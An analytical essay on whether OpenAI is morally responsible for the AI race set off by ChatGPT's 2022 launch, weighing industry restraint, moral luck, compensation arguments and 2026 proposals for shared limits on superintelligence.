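In autumn 2022, Google and Anthropic were both holding chatbots back, Google mostly to protect its reputation and Anthropic because it feared a race. The blog New Savanna (2023) quotes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers. It found that fears of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal mayhem had slowed the technology companies, but that after ChatGPT's release "none of that mattered as much".

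Soon after ChatGPT launched, Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, and Meta staff shared memos asking for faster approval of AI products, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A second launch could not have had this effect, because the companies' restraint would already have ended.

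Pichai's remark that he "knew the window had shifted", apparently meaning that people would now accept such a product from Google, supports the same account. The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously* quotes him as saying he was excited, "contrary to what people outside felt". His excitement suggests that he had been hoping for this permission, so Google's restraint was probably real but not deeply held.

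One objection is that the companies had no agreement and some of their caution was commercial. Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) attributes Google's caution to concern about risks and harms. But Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, told reporters that Google had simply lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Anthropic had not announced its decision, so nobody outside the company could have respected it.

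The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people limit their own freedom under shared rules, they have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit. OpenAI did benefit from other companies' restraint, since it had almost no competition at launch. But Hart's argument applies only where people follow shared rules, and the companies had none, so OpenAI owed its rivals nothing under that argument. If the companies had made such rules by agreeing to keep their products off the market, they might have broken competition law.

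A critic can answer that the duty is to the public. Suppose a farmer builds a dam to water his own fields, and it also protects the village below. Someone who breaches the dam can't excuse the flooding by pointing out that the farmer built it only for his crops. Similarly, if the companies' caution was giving the world more time, ending it did harm, whatever reasons the companies had for being cautious.

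A company that launches first is responsible for ending its rivals' restraint only if it knew they were holding back. Anyone who had tried LaMDA's conversation about dogs could see that Google was, but Anthropic's restraint was not visible. OpenAI could therefore have known about Google, its largest rival, and could have guessed that a hit would change Google's mind. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have expected ChatGPT to be a hit.

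### Showing what the public wanted

Economists have long noticed that when the first business to try something new succeeds, everyone else learns that the idea works without having paid to test it. ChatGPT's success showed every competitor and investor that a general chatbot could attract millions of people, and a second launch could only have confirmed it.

Investors acted on the news at once. In a February 2023 New York Times column, which Picciano (2023) reprints in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, Kevin Roose described a "feeding frenzy". BuzzFeed's share price more than doubled when the media company announced that it would use OpenAI's technology to make lists and quizzes. How much extra money went into building AI is much less certain.

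The objection is that OpenAI did not expect this. According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's BlenderBot had flopped, and some OpenAI staff thought the public would find a chatbot built on a two-year-old model boring.

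So part of the case against OpenAI rests on a result that the company didn't expect. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases where people get more or less blame because of results outside their control. In the 1970s, Thomas Nagel gave the example of a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself terribly, and so will everybody else. Another driver who is just as careless and has equally bad brakes, but meets no child, gets home and forgets about it.

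Meta is the driver who got home in this comparison. Its BlenderBot 3 was also free and labelled as research, but hardly anyone cared. If results outside a company's control should not affect blame, OpenAI deserves more blame than Meta only because it took a larger risk. Its risk was somewhat larger, since its model was better and more people were likely to want it. But a critic who thinks that OpenAI behaved terribly and Meta did nothing wrong is relying heavily on how things turned out.

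Susan Wolf proposed a compromise in 2001. She thinks that the two drivers are equally at fault, but that the one who hit the child ought to feel a special connection to what happened and try to make amends. We would think badly of him if he pointed out, correctly, that he had only been unlucky. On this view, OpenAI's surprise may lessen its blame for the decision but not its responsibility to deal with the results.

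A modest reception for ChatGPT was the reasonable forecast, but OpenAI had reason to allow for a small chance of an enormous one. Brockman had been sure that GPT-4 would change the world but had not expected people to want GPT-3.5. He also told Stratechery that the testers' behaviour, looked at closely, had shown some signs of demand. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had been a hit with consumers that summer. According to Roose, some executives worried that a rival's chatbot might upstage them before GPT-4 was ready, which suggests they thought people might want one.

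In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if he omits a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a race would do 100 units of harm and OpenAI saw a 3% chance of starting one, so the expected harm was 3 units. If waiting a year would have prevented all of it but lost the company 5 units, Hand's test would not require OpenAI to wait, though it would still require any precaution whose burden was smaller than the expected harm it prevented. If OpenAI really expected no more than 100,000 users in the first week, it could have closed registration at 500,000 and, on its own forecast, lost nothing, so the cap would have been worth having even if it removed only a third of the expected harm.

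Even with a cap on users, a waiting list of several million people would have shown Google most of what it needed to know about demand. But OpenAI would have had some time to think about the consequences of the launch.

### An example for others to copy

OpenAI also showed other companies how to release a chatbot. It made ChatGPT free, called it research, and kept improving its safeguards after the public had started using it. Google later called Bard an "experiment" when it opened the chatbot to the public. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, which excerpts an article written for the launch's third anniversary, says OpenAI told its staff not to frame the release as a product launch. The article credits ChatGPT with making the chatbot the main way people use language models.

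OpenAI had taken more care with DALL-E 2, where it blocked certain words and phrases. Roose reports that some executives, including Altman, found those measures heavy-handed, and that the company gave ChatGPT more freedom on politics, sex and religion. Yann LeCun complained in January 2023 that Meta's BlenderBot had been boring "because it was made safe". Meta had, for instance, directed it to change the subject when a user asked about religion. Competitors could compare the two chatbots and easily conclude that Meta had lost its audience by being cautious.

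A defender can say that OpenAI invented very little of this. Google had kept a "beta" label on Gmail for five years, and BlenderBot was free and officially a research project. Companies that copied ChatGPT also chose which parts of its launch to copy. Google used a waiting list for Bard, and Anthropic sold Claude to businesses before it offered the public a free version.

OpenAI bears some responsibility for the parts of the ChatGPT launch that others predictably imitated, because its success gave them a reason to copy it that earlier failures had not. BlenderBot and Galactica had shown that releasing an unfinished system brings ridicule, while ChatGPT showed that it could also bring millions of users and $10 billion from Microsoft. An unnamed Google employee told The Washington Post that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for", so it could get away with more.

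Whether the launch set a bad example is a separate question. Many researchers agree with OpenAI that a company can learn about some harms only by letting people use a system. This was a reasonable way to learn with GPT-3.5, whose mistakes were mostly embarrassing. It becomes more dangerous as models improve, because the first serious mistake may be irreversible. OpenAI's description of the launch as research became less convincing about two months later, when the company announced a $20 monthly subscription.

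### The excuse that followers have

One argument for holding the first company more responsible is that its followers have an excuse it lacks. When one person in a stadium stands up to see better, the people behind must stand too or lose their view. Similarly, Google could say in 2023 that a popular product threatened its main business, while OpenAI, on this argument, had faced no such threat.

That is too simple, given the reporting about November 2022. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, says that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November and that Altman then ordered his staff to rush out their own. One source remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

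Roose told much the same story in 2023 without naming the rival. In a slightly different account from Forbes, quoted by Willison, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot for more specialised products and returned to it after those failed to catch on internally and image generators had taken off. Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may be the same people. Still, several news organisations have reported that fear of a competitor played a part, so it would be unfair to say OpenAI felt no pressure.

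OpenAI's excuse is weaker than Google's. Google was responding to a product with millions of users, while OpenAI was responding to a rumour that Anthropic might launch a chatbot. Anthropic had in fact decided to wait. OpenAI also had much less to lose by waiting. With GPT-4 nearly ready, it could have let Anthropic have the attention for a few months and then released something better.

Anthropic's silence about its decision to delay Claude may have made matters worse. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of "costly signals", which are actions or promises that a company or government will be penalised for if it does not follow through. Helen Toner, then still on OpenAI's board, was a co-author. The study treats the delay as a sign of Anthropic's willingness to avoid frantic corner-cutting. But a signal only works if somebody receives it, and in November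 2022 OpenAI heard about the chatbot but apparently not about the decision to hold it back. Without knowing about that decision, an outsider could not distinguish Anthropic's restraint from preparation for a launch.

Anthropic could have announced that it had a powerful chatbot and would not release it. That might have calmed OpenAI, or it might have led every other laboratory to rush to build one. It isn't obvious that Anthropic was wrong to stay quiet, but a company's restraint can't influence others if they don't know about it.

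### What the first company gains

The remaining ground for responsibility has little to do with fault. By OpenAI's tenth anniversary, in December 2025, 800 million people used its products every week and a million businesses were customers, according to *Joining OpenAI at 10* by Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive. Simo called OpenAI "the fastest-scaling company in history" and said that nobody had planned a consumer business at the start.

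Early users provide valuable feedback as well as subscription revenue. Noam Shazeer of Character.AI said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he used their feedback to improve his product. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, thought that OpenAI's real advantage came from releasing models and collecting people's reactions to them, and that its technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's.

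An American case shows how someone who gains at another's expense can owe them compensation without having done anything wrong. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, replacing the ropes as they wore out, and the ship battered the dock. The court thought the crew had acted sensibly, but it still made the shipowner pay $500 because the company had deliberately saved its ship at the dock owner's expense. By the same reasoning, OpenAI might owe something to people harmed by the race even if launching ChatGPT was reasonable.

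Replaceability does little to weaken this argument. If Google had launched first, it would have had the early users and the obligations that came with them. OpenAI launched first, so it got both, even if the defender is right that another company would otherwise have gone first.

Other objections are stronger. Quartz compares the race since ChatGPT to musical chairs because the lead has changed hands so often, and calls every advantage temporary. ChatGPT also lost money at first, because each conversation cost OpenAI several cents in computing. Later companies have profited too, so it is not clear why the first should pay for all of them. And the dock case involved one owner and a $500 bill, whereas nobody can say exactly who lost what from an earlier AI race.

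These objections limit the debt but do not cancel it. Each company could contribute in proportion to what it has gained, and OpenAI's share would still be large. Since there is no single victim to compensate, the money could pay for safety research outside OpenAI or independent testing of its models. OpenAI promises in *Our principles* to work with other companies, governments and society on the new risks that AI brings. That is welcome, but the debt should also be set at a specific amount, and someone outside OpenAI should check that it has been paid.

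### What ChatGPT was first at

ChatGPT was far from the first chatbot the public could use. Microsoft released Tay in 2016 and withdrew it in less than a day, after users taught it to praise Hitler. Three chatbots built on large language models, BlenderBot, Character.AI and Galactica, came out in the months before ChatGPT. People call ChatGPT the first in the same loose sense that they call the iPhone the first smartphone, meaning that it was the first one very many of them wanted.

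If a chatbot counts as comparable to ChatGPT only when it is good enough to have roughly the same effects, then critics who blame OpenAI for releasing the first comparable chatbot come close to blaming it for making a good one. Meta released a chatbot earlier but escapes this blame because its product was worse.

The grounds suggest a solution, because none of them depends on who launched first. Google changed course because ChatGPT was popular, and rivals copied it and OpenAI grew rich from it for the same reason. The responsibility comes from having made the breakthrough, and it is fair to ask more of a company that has reason to think it is about to make one. In November 2022 OpenAI only half suspected that ChatGPT would be a breakthrough. It was certain about GPT-4, and waited about six months after training ended to release it.

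It also matters whether OpenAI was at fault for releasing a chatbot at all or for how it released it. If going first were always wrong, every company would have had to wait for another, and none could ever have launched. That would be a good outcome for some technologies, but few critics think it would have been for a chatbot as weak as GPT-3.5. The public would also have learned about AI much later.

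It is more plausible that the first company owes extra care. OpenAI's record on this is poor in places. It gave its staff two weeks to prepare the launch. According to the report Willison quotes, many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. Toner says the board had no warning. But OpenAI had also trained the chatbot with human feedback, paid people to test it and published a list of its faults.

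A more careful launch might have set off the race just as surely. A free chatbot released with GPT-4 in March, after consultation with the board and every safety team, would still have shown Google what the public wanted. OpenAI is most plainly at fault for its haste and its failure to tell people beforehand, but these probably did less to start the race than the decision to offer a good chatbot free to everyone.

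### OpenAI's call for shared standards

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of the launch, Altman called the original ChatGPT a "bumbling preview" in a post on X (The Free Press Journal, 2026). The same day, he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a laboratory would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

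OpenAI had already called for shared safety principles in *AI progress and recommendations*. In the new essay, it gives a reason that bears directly on going first: without common rules, cautious companies fall behind. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. As an example, it cites its own pause in September 2026, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

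In 2022, OpenAI put the cautious companies, Google and Anthropic, at a disadvantage. Applied to that year, the essay's reasoning supports the critics' argument about restraint. When no standards exist, a company that moves first makes waiting a greater disadvantage for all the others, which gives them a good reason to stop waiting.

OpenAI is not necessarily hypocritical. The essay is about superintelligence, and GPT-3.5 was a very long way from that. A company can also learn from what happened. A defender might even cite the essay to argue that the whole industry and its regulators had failed to make rules, so it is unfair to single out OpenAI for acting without them. But the September pause showed that a company can hold back without shared standards if it accepts the disadvantages.

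The proposal would not yet prevent another launch like the one in 2022. The essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen if one did not (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The essay suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that this score is hard to compare between laboratories (Diario TI, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*).

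Amodei, who published his own proposal a few hours earlier, wants a law instead. Diario TI reports that under his proposal, public agencies or licensed testers would examine new models and could block their training or release. This is more useful for the problem of who goes first, because a voluntary standard holds back the companies that were already inclined to wait, and they would still have to wonder, as OpenAI did about Anthropic, whether a rival was two weeks from launching.
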